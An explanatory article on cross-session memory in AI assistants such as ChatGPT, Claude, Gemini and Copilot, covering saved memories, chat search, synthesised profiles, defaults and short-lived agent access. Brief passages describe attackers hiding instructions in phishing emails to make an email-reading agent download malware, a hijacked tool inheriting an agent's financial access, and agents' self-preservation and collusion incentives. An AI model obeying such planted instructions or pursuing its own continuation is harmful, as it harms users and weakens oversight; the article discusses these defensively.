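# Persistent memory in commercial AI assistants and the pressure against impermanence

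## What does it mean for an assistant to remember or to forget?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around large language models, programs that produce text by predicting how a given text continues. Early versions started every conversation afresh, so someone who had mentioned a nut allergy on Monday had to mention it again on Tuesday. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began to change that in April 2024 with a feature that stored facts mostly at the user's request. In April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process that draws on past chats without being asked. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of assistant memory, lists seven products that keep user information between sessions, including Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Information that an assistant keeps from one conversation and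 uses in later ones is generally called cross-session memory.

OpenAI says it offers persistent memory for convenience, so that a new chat can start from shared context rather than from scratch. But for agents, which act in other software as well as answer questions, some safety researchers and security agencies recommend that access, and in some designs memory too, end when the task ends. Both positions start from the fact, perhaps surprising to users, that an assistant's language model retains no conversations.

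### Where the memory sits

A model's general knowledge comes from training, which finished before the conversation began. Any information it has about a particular user comes from the text of the current request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a manual for developers who build on Claude, describes the standard interface as stateless, meaning the developer's software must send the full conversation every time. To ask an eleventh question, the software sends the ten earlier questions and answers along with the new question. The model processes all of this, returns one answer and keeps nothing. A developer can even write the earlier answers by hand, and the model will still continue from them. OpenAI can store the history for a developer, but according to its *Conversation state*, it still charges for all the earlier text at every turn, which is consistent with the model having to process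 that text again.

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can handle in one request, including its own reply. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives a size of one million tokens for the company's current models. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be roughly 2,500 pages. When a long chat approaches the limit, Claude can summarise the older messages to make room, while the full transcript stays in the user's history. Text can therefore leave the context window while the company still stores it.

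Losing text in this way is accidental forgetting, and it can be dangerous. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) gives examples of an agent that loses the safety instructions at the start of its context and another that loses a user's medical allergies and proposes something harmful. A bigger context window helps only up to a point. Anthropic reports that accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, which is one reason not to include everything a user has ever written.

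Continuity between conversations comes from the software around the model, which saves information outside the model, selects what seems relevant and places it in the context window of a later conversation. Products differ a good deal in how they save and select. This arrangement makes forgetting easier in principle. Jarin and colleagues distinguish information inside a model's parameters, which takes special retraining or editing to remove, from stored text, which a system can filter out or set to expire.

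### Four things that can persist

The most familiar thing an assistant carries over is information about the user, such as a job, a diet or the name of a colleague. It may also keep access to accounts through a connector, a link that lets it read or act in another service such as email or a calendar. It may keep instructions or scheduled work, such as checking for new invoices every Monday. An agent could also, at least in theory, keep aims of its own and pursue them from one task to the next whether or not anyone has asked.

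*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) divides persistence more finely, into six kinds that include resumable tasks, learned procedures and lasting authority to act. Its main warning is that lasting permissions pose a different kind of risk from lasting memories. A wrong memory produces a wrong answer, which the user may notice and correct, but a leftover permission lets the assistant, or anyone who hijacks it, move money or read mail. Permission that stays valid after the task for which the user granted it is called standing access.

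The risks also combine. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry state from task to task, groups memory with permissions, credentials, commitments and the triggers for scheduled actions. An out-of-date preference matters more when a scheduled job reads it and has permission to act on it.

Memory in commercial assistants mainly supplies information, access and instructions. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists what Claude keeps from chats: the user's role and projects, people and places in the user's life, style preferences, and continuing work. These entries describe the user and the user's work, not goals of Claude's own. The distinction isn't firm, though, because a stored instruction such as "always keep my costs down" will steer later conversations much as a goal would, even though the user wrote it and may have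 meant it for only one purchase.

### Building an agent to end

Designed impermanence means building an agent so that its memory, access and running processes end at a set time or when the task does.

Three practices limit how long an agent's access, workspace and authority last. The first is the short-lived credential, a digital key that proves to another service that a piece of software may act there. If the key stops working when the job is done, a copy that a thief finds later is worthless. The second is teardown, in which the system deletes the agent's temporary workspace, including its files, notes and running processes. Subagents, helpers that a main agent starts for a single job, often come close to this. *Model Medicine* (2026) describes a main agent with a lasting identity and memory files it can edit, and a subagent that runs on the same model but cannot write to any such files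 and whose experience ends with its task. The third is delegation with an end date, in which whoever gives an agent authority states when it expires.

Any one of these can be present without the others. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute, observes that organisations commonly deploy short-lived agents, but that not all realise the agents' credentials and authorisations should be equally short-lived. As a result, an agent's credentials can still work after the agent is gone.

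An early statement of the underlying idea is in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Drexler proposed a large collection of AI services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", in place of the common picture of advanced AI as one powerful agent with long-range goals. He argued that self-preservation and acquiring resources are useful to a system whose objectives extend into the indefinite future, but not to one that performs an episodic task within a fixed period, however intelligent it is. He also pointed out that collusion would be harder for fixed, memory-free copies of a system, each answering one problem without knowledge of the others.

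Drexler wanted systems to have broad knowledge but bounded tasks. His standard example was translation, which benefits from knowledge of history, chemistry and many other subjects but ends when the text is done. He thought such limits were natural as well as safe, because services have to be completed without undue cost or delay. A personal assistant is a harder case, because its user may want it to remember what happened last time.

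Official practical advice is recent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to replace long-lived secrets with "ephemeral credentials that expire when the job is complete". It also advises them to limit each entitlement to the resources, operations and period that the work needs, revoke elevated rights as soon as a subtask is over, and set expiry timers on delegation from one agent to another. The agencies focus more on isolating and sandboxing a running agent than on tearing down its environment afterwards. They treat lasting aims as a separate problem and recommend that operators compare an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts.

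Safety designers want impermanence because it limits how long a mistake can do damage. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. Later an attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments under an identity that looks legitimate in the logs. If the access had ended with each purchase, the attacker would have inherited less, and someone could have asked at each new grant whether the agent needed so much. The same reasoning applies to memory. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) notes that one interaction can shape an agent's behaviour long after its original context has disappeared, but that research has not yet established how common this is in deployed systems.

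Repeated review may not work as well as hoped. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading so they can keep working. A monthly renewal that everyone approves in two seconds would protect nobody. *Model Medicine* raises a separate concern, that a subagent unable to build on experience may do systematically poorer work, but the claim is conditional and starts from a subagent's report about itself, which is weak evidence.

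### A tax return, six months later

Suppose a self-employed illustrator uses an assistant to prepare her tax return in April. She connects her email account and a folder of receipts, explains that she works from home and has a new baby, and asks the assistant to look for deductible expenses.

In the version built to forget, the assistant works in a temporary environment with permission to read one folder and a limited set of emails. When she files the return, the permissions lapse, the system deletes the environment, and the finished return goes into her own files. In the version built to remember, the connections stay open, the assistant keeps notes on what it has learned about her, and she accepts its offer to collect new receipts each month. By October, the second version has those notes and the receipts collected since she filed, while the first has neither.

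| | Built to forget | Built to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Information about her | Nothing | The April chat; notes that she is self-employed, works from home and has a baby |
| Access to accounts | None | Her mailbox and receipts folder |
| Instructions and scheduled work | None | A monthly search for receipts |
| Aims of its own | None | None |

That month the tax office asks about her home-office deduction. The remembering assistant can find the receipts, explain the April calculation and draft a reply in one go. With the forgetful one, she has to reconnect the folder, supply the return and describe her circumstances again. If she never wrote down why she chose a particular figure, the reasoning may be lost.

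Now suppose she took a salaried job in August and never mentioned it. The note that she is self-employed is out of date and will affect any advice she asks for until something corrects it. The assistant's continued access to her mailbox is more serious. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe attackers who hide instructions in phishing emails to make an email-reading agent download malware. If such a message arrives in July, the monthly search may pick it up. The forgetful assistant has no access to the mailbox in July, so the message can't affect it. Impermanence ends the agent's involvement but doesn't undo the consequences, and neither design repairs an error in the return she has already filed.

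An actual product might hold less than the table suggests. Claude does not write government ID or financial account numbers to memory, even on request, and it leaves out health and religion unless the user opts in. But if she typed an account number in the April chat, it stays in her history for as long as the chat does, and on paid plans Claude can search past chats.

### Deletion, expiry and two kinds of retention

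Deletion is removal at someone's request, while expiry is automatic removal at a set time. Developers' tools already offer both, so short lifetimes pose no great technical difficulty. OpenAI keeps an individual response for 30 days by default, but sets no such limit on a "conversation object", its container for a continuing exchange. In a trial feature that stores conversations for developers, Anthropic lets a thread expire five minutes after the last request and deletes it within an hour of its last use.

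Deletion leaves the work to the user, who has to know that a record exists, remember it months later and find every copy. Finding every copy is hard because the system can write a derived memory from a source (the chat, file or email where the information first appeared). According to Anthropic, deleting a conversation in Claude's current memory system does not delete the entries that came from it, and the user has to delete those separately. If the illustrator erases her April chat in October, the note about her baby stays. Expiry spares her the search, but a designer has to guess in advance how long she will need something, and people can need tax records for years.

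Some controls and features look like forgetting but don't remove the memory. Pausing Claude's memory stops its use but keeps the contents. ChatGPT's background process can update a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say, after the trip, that the user went, which keeps the memory accurate but doesn't delete it.

Businesses often use "retention" to mean either data retention, which is how long a company keeps stored data, or customer retention, which is the share of users who keep using a product. An assistant's memory can affect both. A user who moved to a competitor would have to rebuild the profile that the company stores, so a company that sets an early expiry date for it may lose users as well as data.

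## How do assistants carry information from one conversation to the next?

The profile that a departing user would have to rebuild is mostly ordinary text. OpenAI's first version, in 2024, was a list of short notes. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added ways to draw on whole past chats, and by August 2026 ChatGPT and Claude each kept a profile that the software updates as new information arrives. With each change, the software selected more of the information automatically, so users had to ask for less.

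### Saved memories

According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company began testing memory in February 2024 with a small share of free and paying users. It launched the feature in April and made it generally available to free users in September.

A saved memory is a short stored statement. One of OpenAI's examples is about a toddler who loves jellyfish. Suppose her father mentions this while asking ChatGPT about something else. The model usually saves such a detail through a tool call, which is a structured request that the software around the model carries out. Here it would ask the software to store a line such as "has a toddler who loves jellyfish". The software then adds that line and the father's other saved lines to the context of later chats. When he asks for help with a birthday card, the model suggests a jellyfish in a party hat, using only the saved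 line and not the conversation it came from.

Some saved memories work more like standing instructions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a kindergarten teacher prefers 50-minute lessons with follow-up activities, and her later lesson plans follow that pattern without her asking. OpenAI explained at launch that memories aren't tied to particular conversations, so deleting the chat about the toddler doesn't delete the memory about jellyfish.

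According to the 2024 announcement, ChatGPT could save details without being asked, though OpenAI tried to steer it away from doing this with health information. OpenAI later admitted that in practice the system relied on strong cues such as the word "remember". In response to testers' feedback, the company added a "Memory updated" notice so that users could see when ChatGPT had saved something and remove it if they objected.

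OpenAI has been fairly frank about the weaknesses of this design, comparing it to talking with someone who takes a few notes and forgets everything else. The notes also went out of date, because the system wrote them only during conversations and no later process checked them. But a short list has the advantage of being predictable. OpenAI's current help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything the user wants ChatGPT always to keep in mind. They stay until the user deletes them, whereas the details that ChatGPT draws from past chats can change as the system updates which details it treats as useful.

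### Searching and summarising past chats

An assistant can use old chats by searching them when a question comes in, or by summarizing them beforehand. By autumn 2025 Claude did both, which makes it convenient for comparing the two methods.

Claude's search of past chats came first, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Team and Enterprise, incognito for all* dates an early version to August 2025, on some of the paid plans. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's context before the model answers. If a user asks "what did we discuss about the Lisbon office?", Claude sends a search request, receives passages from earlier chats and writes its answer from them. According to Anthropic, the search appears in the conversation as a tool call and the answer links to the original chats.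 Each search covers either all the chats outside projects or the chats inside one project.

Retrieval keeps the original wording available for the user to check, but something has to trigger the search. The question "What did we discuss?" obviously calls for one. A request to "suggest somewhere for the team lunch" doesn't obviously call for one, even if a colleague's nut allergy came up three weeks ago, because nothing in the request indicates that an earlier conversation contains a useful fact.

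A summary written in advance avoids that problem because it is already in the context. Anthropic introduced one for business customers in September 2025, announcing it in *Bringing memory to teams at work*. Claude condensed a user's conversations into a single text about the user's role, projects and working habits. The software updated this text every 24 hours and supplied it to every new chat outside a project. If a user told Claude on Tuesday morning that a client had cancelled, a new chat that afternoon might still treat the client as active. The user could avoid the delay by telling Claude to edit the summary, and the edit applied from the next conversation.

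The daily update also helped users remove information, because the summary depended on the conversations that still existed. A deleted chat dropped out of it within a day. The separate entries that have since replaced the summary don't drop out this way when a chat is deleted.

ChatGPT's equivalent was the background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could refer to all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved list, starting with Plus and Pro subscribers. Dreaming goes through many chats and produces what OpenAI calls a memory state, which ChatGPT then uses in new chats. If a user once said they like Thai food, ChatGPT might suggest a Thai restaurant when they ask what to have for lunch, even though they never asked it to remember the preference.

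This is synthesised memory, and a short profile of several hundred conversations has to leave most of them out. The software chooses what to keep, and the user doesn't know what it chose. That may be why OpenAI kept the saved list alongside the first version of dreaming, which OpenAI later said was never good enough to work alone.

Free users received a lighter version in June 2025 that drew on recent conversations and offered only short-term continuity. OpenAI says dreaming was then limited to Plus and Pro, so the free version presumably did less background processing.

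Google's Gemini app began recalling past chats in February 2025 for subscribers to its paid Gemini Advanced plan. In August Google added automatic personalisation from those chats, switched on by default. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical account of its later system, treats the use of past chats as personalisation inside a single product. Google already had a separate way to reach other products, but users had to know which product held the information and name it, for example by typing "@Gmail" to have Gemini look up a flight.

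### Profiles that keep changing

On 4 June 2026, Bonifacic (2026) reported the next version of ChatGPT's memory in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. OpenAI calls it Dreaming V3 and the 2025 background process Dreaming V0. The company's comparison of its systems lists saved memories plus Dreaming V0 for 2025 and Dreaming V3 alone for 2026. Users can still keep saved memories, but the background process that once supplemented them has become the main system.

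OpenAI gives staleness, correctness and scale as the reasons for the redesign. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some with years of conversations, and repeatedly processing all that material takes a lot of computing. OpenAI reports that it could offer free users a version of dreaming it considered good enough only after cutting the computing needed to serve them by a factor of about five.

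The new system handles preferences as well as facts. OpenAI says a preference can be an instruction ("don't bring up Stan again"), a constraint ("I'm vegetarian") or something the user merely implied. If someone mentions living near San Francisco, ChatGPT should offer local options when that matters, even though the person expressed no preference. To follow the instruction about Stan, the system has to retain something about him.

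According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past conversations, saved memories, custom instructions (guidance that the user writes in the settings), files in the user's Library, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Which of these apply depends on the plan and region. A user who wants to know where ChatGPT learned something may therefore have to check several places.

Users see a page summarizing ChatGPT's memories, which are themselves synthesized from chats. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the page's categories, which include work, hobbies, travel and education, and its options to correct an entry or ask ChatGPT not to mention it again. OpenAI says the page gives the highlights and suggests asking the model for more detail on any particular area.

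Anthropic's *Release notes* record that on 10 July 2026 Claude's memory changed from a daily summary to individual entries sorted by category. Claude reads and updates these entries during a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes them as short files, listed by topic. If a user mentions that a project deadline has moved to September, Claude can change the relevant file immediately, so the next conversation starts with the new date. With the daily summary, that update could have taken a day. The changeover was gradual, and Anthropic's help page still has instructions for Enterprise customers on the older system.

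ChatGPT's profile comes largely from a process that reviews many chats afterward, while Claude's comes from edits made as the user talks. The background process can find a pattern that no single chat would reveal, but the user isn't there to see what it infers. Writing during the chat is faster and leaves each fact in one identifiable file. Anthropic points out that a user who corrects a company's old name in one file fixes it for every later conversation. A misunderstanding that Claude saves must also carry into later conversations, including those on the same day.

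On 25 August 2026 Anthropic began sharing these files between chat and Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks such as building spreadsheets and reports. Someone who plans a conference agenda in chat can then ask Cowork for a budget without repeating the city, headcount and speakers. Cowork also saves what comes up during the task to the same memory. Cowork uses memory only when it runs on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's own computer. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* adds that the sharing does not include Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

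When chat and Cowork share memory, a wrong entry can do more harm. A wrong headcount that would give the user a wrong answer in chat can end up in a Cowork budget that the user forwards to someone else.

### Walls inside the memory

Both companies let users keep some memories separate. A single profile used in every conversation would cause trouble for anyone with two competing clients. Each Claude project has its own memory and summary, separate from other projects and from ordinary chats. By default, a ChatGPT project can exchange information with the user's wider memory. If the user chooses project-only memory, ChatGPT uses only conversations from inside the project and keeps the project's contents out of other chats.

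Until August 2026 a user had to make that choice when creating the project. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 14 August, users can now change it later, though the change may take a few hours to take effect. OpenAI doesn't explain the delay, but the system may have to work out what to remove if it has already mixed the project's contents into a synthesised profile. Shared projects always use project-only memory, presumably so that one member's private history can't appear to the others.

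Two weeks later, on 27 August, OpenAI introduced personalised temporary chats, in which ChatGPT draws on existing memories but creates no new ones. The user has to choose this option at the start. Otherwise a temporary chat ignores the user's memory altogether, as all temporary chats did before. A temporary chat becomes an ordinary one, which later chats can draw on, only if the user saves it.

### One trip through two systems

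OpenAI illustrates its memory with a trip to Singapore, and the same trip shows how much changed between 2024 and 2026.

When a user of the 2024 system types "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", the model calls the memory tool and the software stores the sentence. If the user had only asked about hotels, without the word "remember", the system might well have stored nothing. The stored sentence then goes into the context of later chats, whether or not they concern Singapore. No process checks it again after July, so it still describes the trip as upcoming.

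Stale memories can lead to silly answers. In OpenAI's example, a user who has returned home to California asks on a Saturday afternoon for take-out that is still open tonight. ChatGPT assumes the user is still in Singapore, calculates that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning there, and recommends places in Singapore that stay open around the clock, starting with McDonald's delivery.

With Dreaming V3, the user asks for help planning a work trip with a few free days at the end. ChatGPT has stored from earlier chats that the user is interested in wildlife photography and needs strong air conditioning. It uses both facts in the plan and sets aside a day for the bird park and the night safari. It also recommends proper restaurants over crowded food halls for the first evening, because the user dislikes cramped seating when dining alone. Meanwhile, the background process adds the trip to the user's profile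 without the user having to say "remember".

When July is over, the process rewrites the entry in the past tense, and the assistant starts from the user's home town the next time they ask for take-out. It can still use the trip to help answer a question about favourite holidays.

OpenAI chose these examples to show the system working as intended. They leave out the case where the user cancels the trip and never tells ChatGPT. If the system revised the memory only because July had ended, it would record a trip that never happened, and the new entry would look more certain than the old one. Google has reported a very similar mistake in its own system.

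### Selecting from mail and photos

Google released a beta version of Personal Intelligence in January 2026. It lets Gemini answer using a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and other Google services, if the user chooses to connect them. Gemini 3, the model behind the launch, could handle a million tokens in a request, but Venkatachary writes that a typical user's emails and photos exceed that by orders of magnitude. Most of this material therefore has to be left out of any given request, and Google calls choosing what to include "context packing".

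Suppose a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The software first checks whether the question is personal, because a general question can skip the search for personal information and get a faster answer. For this question, the model identifies the information needed, starting with the hotel's location and the dates. It sends search requests to a component that Google calls the Personal Intelligence engine, which looks through recent emails for the booking. Further searches look for past restaurant reservations as a sign of what the user enjoys. The user's saved places may also help. The system then condenses the useful information into the context window, and the model writes its recommendations.

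The searches rely partly on dense retrieval, which converts each document into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the query the same way and picks out the documents whose lists are most similar to the query's. An email headed "Your stay in Lisbon" can then match a search for a hotel booking even if it doesn't contain the word "hotel".

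This approach leaves more of the work until the user asks for something than dreaming does. An email that arrived five minutes ago is in principle available, and the system doesn't need to have predicted last month that a hotel address would matter. But the model must quickly make sense of raw material, much of it written by or about other people. Google has published a list of the mistakes that result, but not how often they occur.

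Some failures occur when the assistant selects which information to use. Gemini may find only a fraction of last month's activities when a user asks for a summary of them. It may also rely too heavily on one fact, which Google calls tunnel vision. For example, a user who likes coffee shops and asks for a trip to Australia may get an itinerary built around coffee shops.

Others come from treating a record as if it described the user's life. A receipt for heavy metal tickets may lead the model to suggest more concerts, even though the user bought them for a brother's birthday. The model can see from a confirmation email that someone bought a book, but not that they returned it the next day, so it recommends the sequel. It may propose an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. Better search wouldn't fully fix these errors, since the missing information may not be in any message.

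Corrections can fail as well. A user who tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Besides storing a correction, the system evidently has to retrieve it at the right moment and give it more weight than many old reservations.

### Memory in Microsoft's office software

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, combines several of these methods. It keeps a list of saved memories that users can manage. Microsoft (2025) told administrators in September 2025 that Copilot would also start to personalise its answers from each user's chat history. The company planned a public preview for that November and general release for January 2026, but repeatedly revised the timetable. In its notice of 1 September 2026, it scheduled general release from the middle of that month to late October.

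*Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, another Microsoft notice copied by the IT company itelio, describes a more unusual feature that reads a worker's emails, chats and meeting transcripts and summarizes the main points. Microsoft began releasing the feature, which is on by default for licensed users, in September 2025 and expected to finish by the end of December 2026. At first, Copilot uses these summaries to answer questions about people. If a worker asks what a colleague has been dealing with lately, the answer might combine an email, a Teams chat and something said in a meeting, which earlier features confined to a single program could not do.

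The colleague wrote the email for the worker, not for Copilot. However, only the worker can see the summaries, and they come only from material the worker could already open.

Microsoft stores Copilot's summaries in the user's own mailbox, each with links to the messages it came from. A summary lasts only as long as its source remains available, so deleting an email also removes the memory derived from it. By contrast, ChatGPT's saved memories and Claude's topic files can remain after their source is deleted. But deleting the source is also the only way to remove an individual Copilot memory, so a worker who needs to keep an email can't delete the memory Copilot derived from it.

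### From paying users to everyone

New forms of memory have usually reached paying customers first, and some took many months to spread.

| Feature | First release | Later rollout |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | April 2024, after a test in February | Free users in September 2024 |
| Gemini's use of past chats | February 2025, for Gemini Advanced subscribers | Automatic and on by default from August 2025; joined by mail, photos and other services in January 2026 (beta) |
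| ChatGPT's use of past chats | April 2025, for Plus and Pro | Lighter version for free users from June 2025 |
| Claude's search of past chats | August 2025 | Paid plans only |
| Claude's daily summary | September 2025, for businesses | Max and Pro from October 2025, free users in March 2026 |
| Copilot's communication memory | September 2025 | Due to finish in December 2026 |
| Copilot's use of chat history | Preview planned for November 2025 | General release planned for September and October 2026 |
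| ChatGPT's Dreaming V3 | June 2026, for US Plus and Pro users | Other countries and free users planned for the following weeks |
| Claude's topic files | July 2026 | Shared with Cowork in August 2026 |

Cost probably explains much of this. Keeping a list of saved lines is cheap, but rereading years of conversation is expensive, and OpenAI extended dreaming to free accounts just after a fivefold saving. Anthropic gave a different reason for starting with businesses. Before expanding memory, it wanted to see how the feature worked in work settings and to keep it away from sensitive subjects.

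### October to December 2026

In the last months of 2026 the companies did more to extend memory to new places than to change how it works. On 29 September OpenAI introduced dots, agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers and pursue a goal between conversations. From 28 October some American users could text their dot. OpenAI says the texting version shares its memory with the dot in the ChatGPT app, so a plan begun in one can continue in the other. According to *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*, Releasebot's collection of OpenAI announcements, dots reached Plus subscribers in supported regions on 2 December.

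Since 4 November, ChatGPT has let users save a reference picture under a name. Someone can upload a photo of their dog as Pepper and later ask for a watercolour of @Pepper without finding the photo again. This resembles the saved memories of 2024 because the user decides what to keep and chooses when to use it.

Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, its own proactive agent, on 21 October. Its release notes up to 12 November list no further change to the topic files.

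Proactive agents do change the last step, when an assistant uses what it has stored. In all the earlier systems, the user spoke first, and the question helped determine which memories were relevant. A dot can send the first message. OpenAI's examples include spotting a price increase and offering to negotiate it down, or pointing out a calendar clash the user had missed. To do either, the agent has to determine, without a question from the user, that something it has stored about them has become relevant.

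## Is memory on unless the user turns it off?

On most personal accounts, the assistant starts collecting information about the user without asking. Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot have some form of memory on by default. ChatGPT does too in most of the world, although OpenAI's current help pages are unclear about it. Workplace plans vary more, and in 2026 Anthropic changed the default for its Enterprise customers from on to off.

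### Starting settings in late 2026

The table shows the default memory settings for new users and organisations. It follows the vendors' documentation, except that the Gemini entries describe the settings at launch.

| Product and plan | Memory at the start | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | On | Sensitive topics off; search of past chats also on for Pro and Max |
| Claude Team and Enterprise, 2026 memory | Off | An owner can turn it on |
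| Claude Enterprise, older memory where it remains | On | An owner can turn it off |
| ChatGPT personal plans, outside Europe | On, judging by announcements from 2025 | Current help page gives no default |
| ChatGPT personal plans, European Economic Area, UK and Switzerland | Use of past chats off in 2025 | Unclear whether this still holds for the 2026 system |
| ChatGPT Business | Not stated, but the wording implies on | Owners and users can turn it off |
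| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not stated | Administrators set it by role |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare and regulated workspaces | Newer memory off | Administrators can allow it |
| Gemini, past chats | On | Since August 2025 |
| Gemini, Gmail, Photos and other Google services | Off | The user chooses what to connect |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | On | Administrators and users can turn it off |

Mistral, a French AI company, reportedly leaves memory off until the user chooses it, which would make it the exception among these vendors.

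A user who wants no memory may have to turn off more than one setting. Claude's Pro and Max plans have separate settings for writing memories and for searching past chats, and both are on by default. If a user turns off only the first, Claude can still bring old conversations into a new one. In ChatGPT, where the older controls still appear, turning off saved memories also turns off the use of past chats, but turning off the use of past chats doesn't turn off saved memories.

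Copilot's memory is on by default, and Microsoft tells administrators they need to act only if they want it off. The control, called enhanced personalization, covers Copilot Chat users with or without a paid Copilot licence. Employees can switch off saved memories or chat history themselves, but they can't turn memory back on if an administrator has turned it off. Administrators can't restrict what kinds of information Copilot saves, so an organisation can't, for example, let it remember formatting preferences but nothing about clients. Microsoft still labels these features a preview.

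### Piecing together ChatGPT's default

OpenAI's help page on memory, updated in autumn 2026, describes what ChatGPT does "when Memory is enabled" and how to turn it off. The page doesn't say whether memory is on by default for new personal accounts.

OpenAI announced in its release notes on 8 May 2025 that the use of past chats would be off by default for Plus and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Elsewhere, every Plus and Pro account that already had memory enabled received the feature automatically. The same rules applied to free accounts in June, when Europeans saw a prompt asking whether they wanted the feature. The technology site BGR reported at the time that both saved memories and the use of chat history were on by default outside Europe. OpenAI's notes don't give a reason for the exception, but it was probably European data-protection law.

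The June 2026 redesign arrived in much the same way. Users get a notice in the product when the new system reaches them, and they can return to the older saved memories or turn memory off. The announcement doesn't mention Europe, so it is unclear whether new users there have to opt in.

Outside Europe, the 2025 upgrade also expanded what the memory setting covered. If someone had left memory on when it meant a short list of notes, ChatGPT could now draw on their past conversations. People who had opted out of memory stayed opted out, but OpenAI treated people who had never looked at the setting the same as people who had deliberately kept it on.

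OpenAI does ask users before collecting some kinds of data. Computer History, introduced for Macs in August 2026, records activity in selected apps and websites so that ChatGPT can use it later. It is off by default, and on business accounts an administrator must grant access before an employee can opt in.

In business workspaces, individual users can disable memory and owners control whether it is available, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. The option to disable memory suggests that it is on by default, but the page doesn't confirm this. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that administrators can give memory to some roles but not others, and that the newer memory has its own setting under the general one. That setting is off by default for healthcare and regulated workspaces, but OpenAI doesn't state the default for other Enterprise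 customers.

### Anthropic reverses its setting for employers

For Enterprise customers, Claude's older memory system was on for the whole organisation unless an owner turned it off. Team plans, for smaller groups, had no organisation-wide control, so each member managed their own setting. In the 2026 version, memory is off on both plans until an owner enables it. Enterprise customers still on the older system keep its default.

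Owners also have a second switch, for sensitive topics, which is off by default too. Before Claude can remember that an employee has diabetes, owners have to enable memory and allow sensitive topics, and the employee has to opt in to sensitive topics. The employee may also have to turn on memory itself. Anthropic's announcement says memory stays off for individual Team and Enterprise users until they turn it on, while its help page says only that members manage their own settings once an owner has enabled it.

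Anthropic doesn't explain the reversal. The change leaves the decision to someone whose job includes thinking about what the company's software stores, which seems sensible now that a note saved in chat can appear in a budget prepared by Cowork. People with personal accounts have no such person, and memory is still on by default for them.

### Sensitive subjects

On every Claude plan, memory leaves out health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity unless the user chooses otherwise. The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice where the user can change the setting. The change applies only to what the user says afterwards, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something in one of these categories. If the user has an old version of the phone app that can't display the notice, Claude doesn't save the item. Memory leaves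 out a few other subjects, including criminal history and immigration status, whatever the user chooses.

This arrangement is more careful than a single switch for everything, but it also excludes useful information. Anthropic's own example of a useful sensitive memory is a gluten allergy, which Claude could take into account when suggesting recipes for the week. By default, the rule that keeps a diagnosis out of memory keeps the allergy out too. The user has to mention it each time, and may well assume that an assistant that remembers their job and their manager's name also remembers their allergy.

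OpenAI instead steers the model away from saving health details unless the user asks it to, and gives the user no switch to control this. OpenAI warns on its current help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Two research groups have since examined what ChatGPT saved.

### Who chooses what ChatGPT saves?

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 users. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and held at least 100 conversations. They used their right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, to obtain a copy of their data, then donated it to the researchers.

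When ChatGPT writes a saved memory, it calls an internal tool named "bio", which leaves a record in the exported data. The researchers searched for these records and traced each one to the user's message just before it. They found memories for 65 of the 80 participants, in 1,058 conversations.

To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started each memory, the researchers searched the user's message for words such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save" and "forget". They found a request in 84 of the 2,050 messages (4%), and counted the other 96% as memories that ChatGPT had started by itself. Only 25 participants had made any such request.

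A keyword search is a rough way to detect a request. Someone who writes "from now on, call me Sam" is plainly asking ChatGPT to remember something, but uses none of the listed words. The paper's examples are also all in English, while 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, and some presumably wrote in their own languages. Both problems would make the 96% too high, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

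The result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. Both could be true if a strong cue includes a plain statement about oneself, like "I'm preparing for a job interview". ChatGPT was selective. Even in conversations where it saved something, only about one message in eleven led to a memory. But ChatGPT mostly made the selection itself, by a rule that users couldn't see and OpenAI could change. In April 2025, for example, the company adjusted when the model then in use saved memories.

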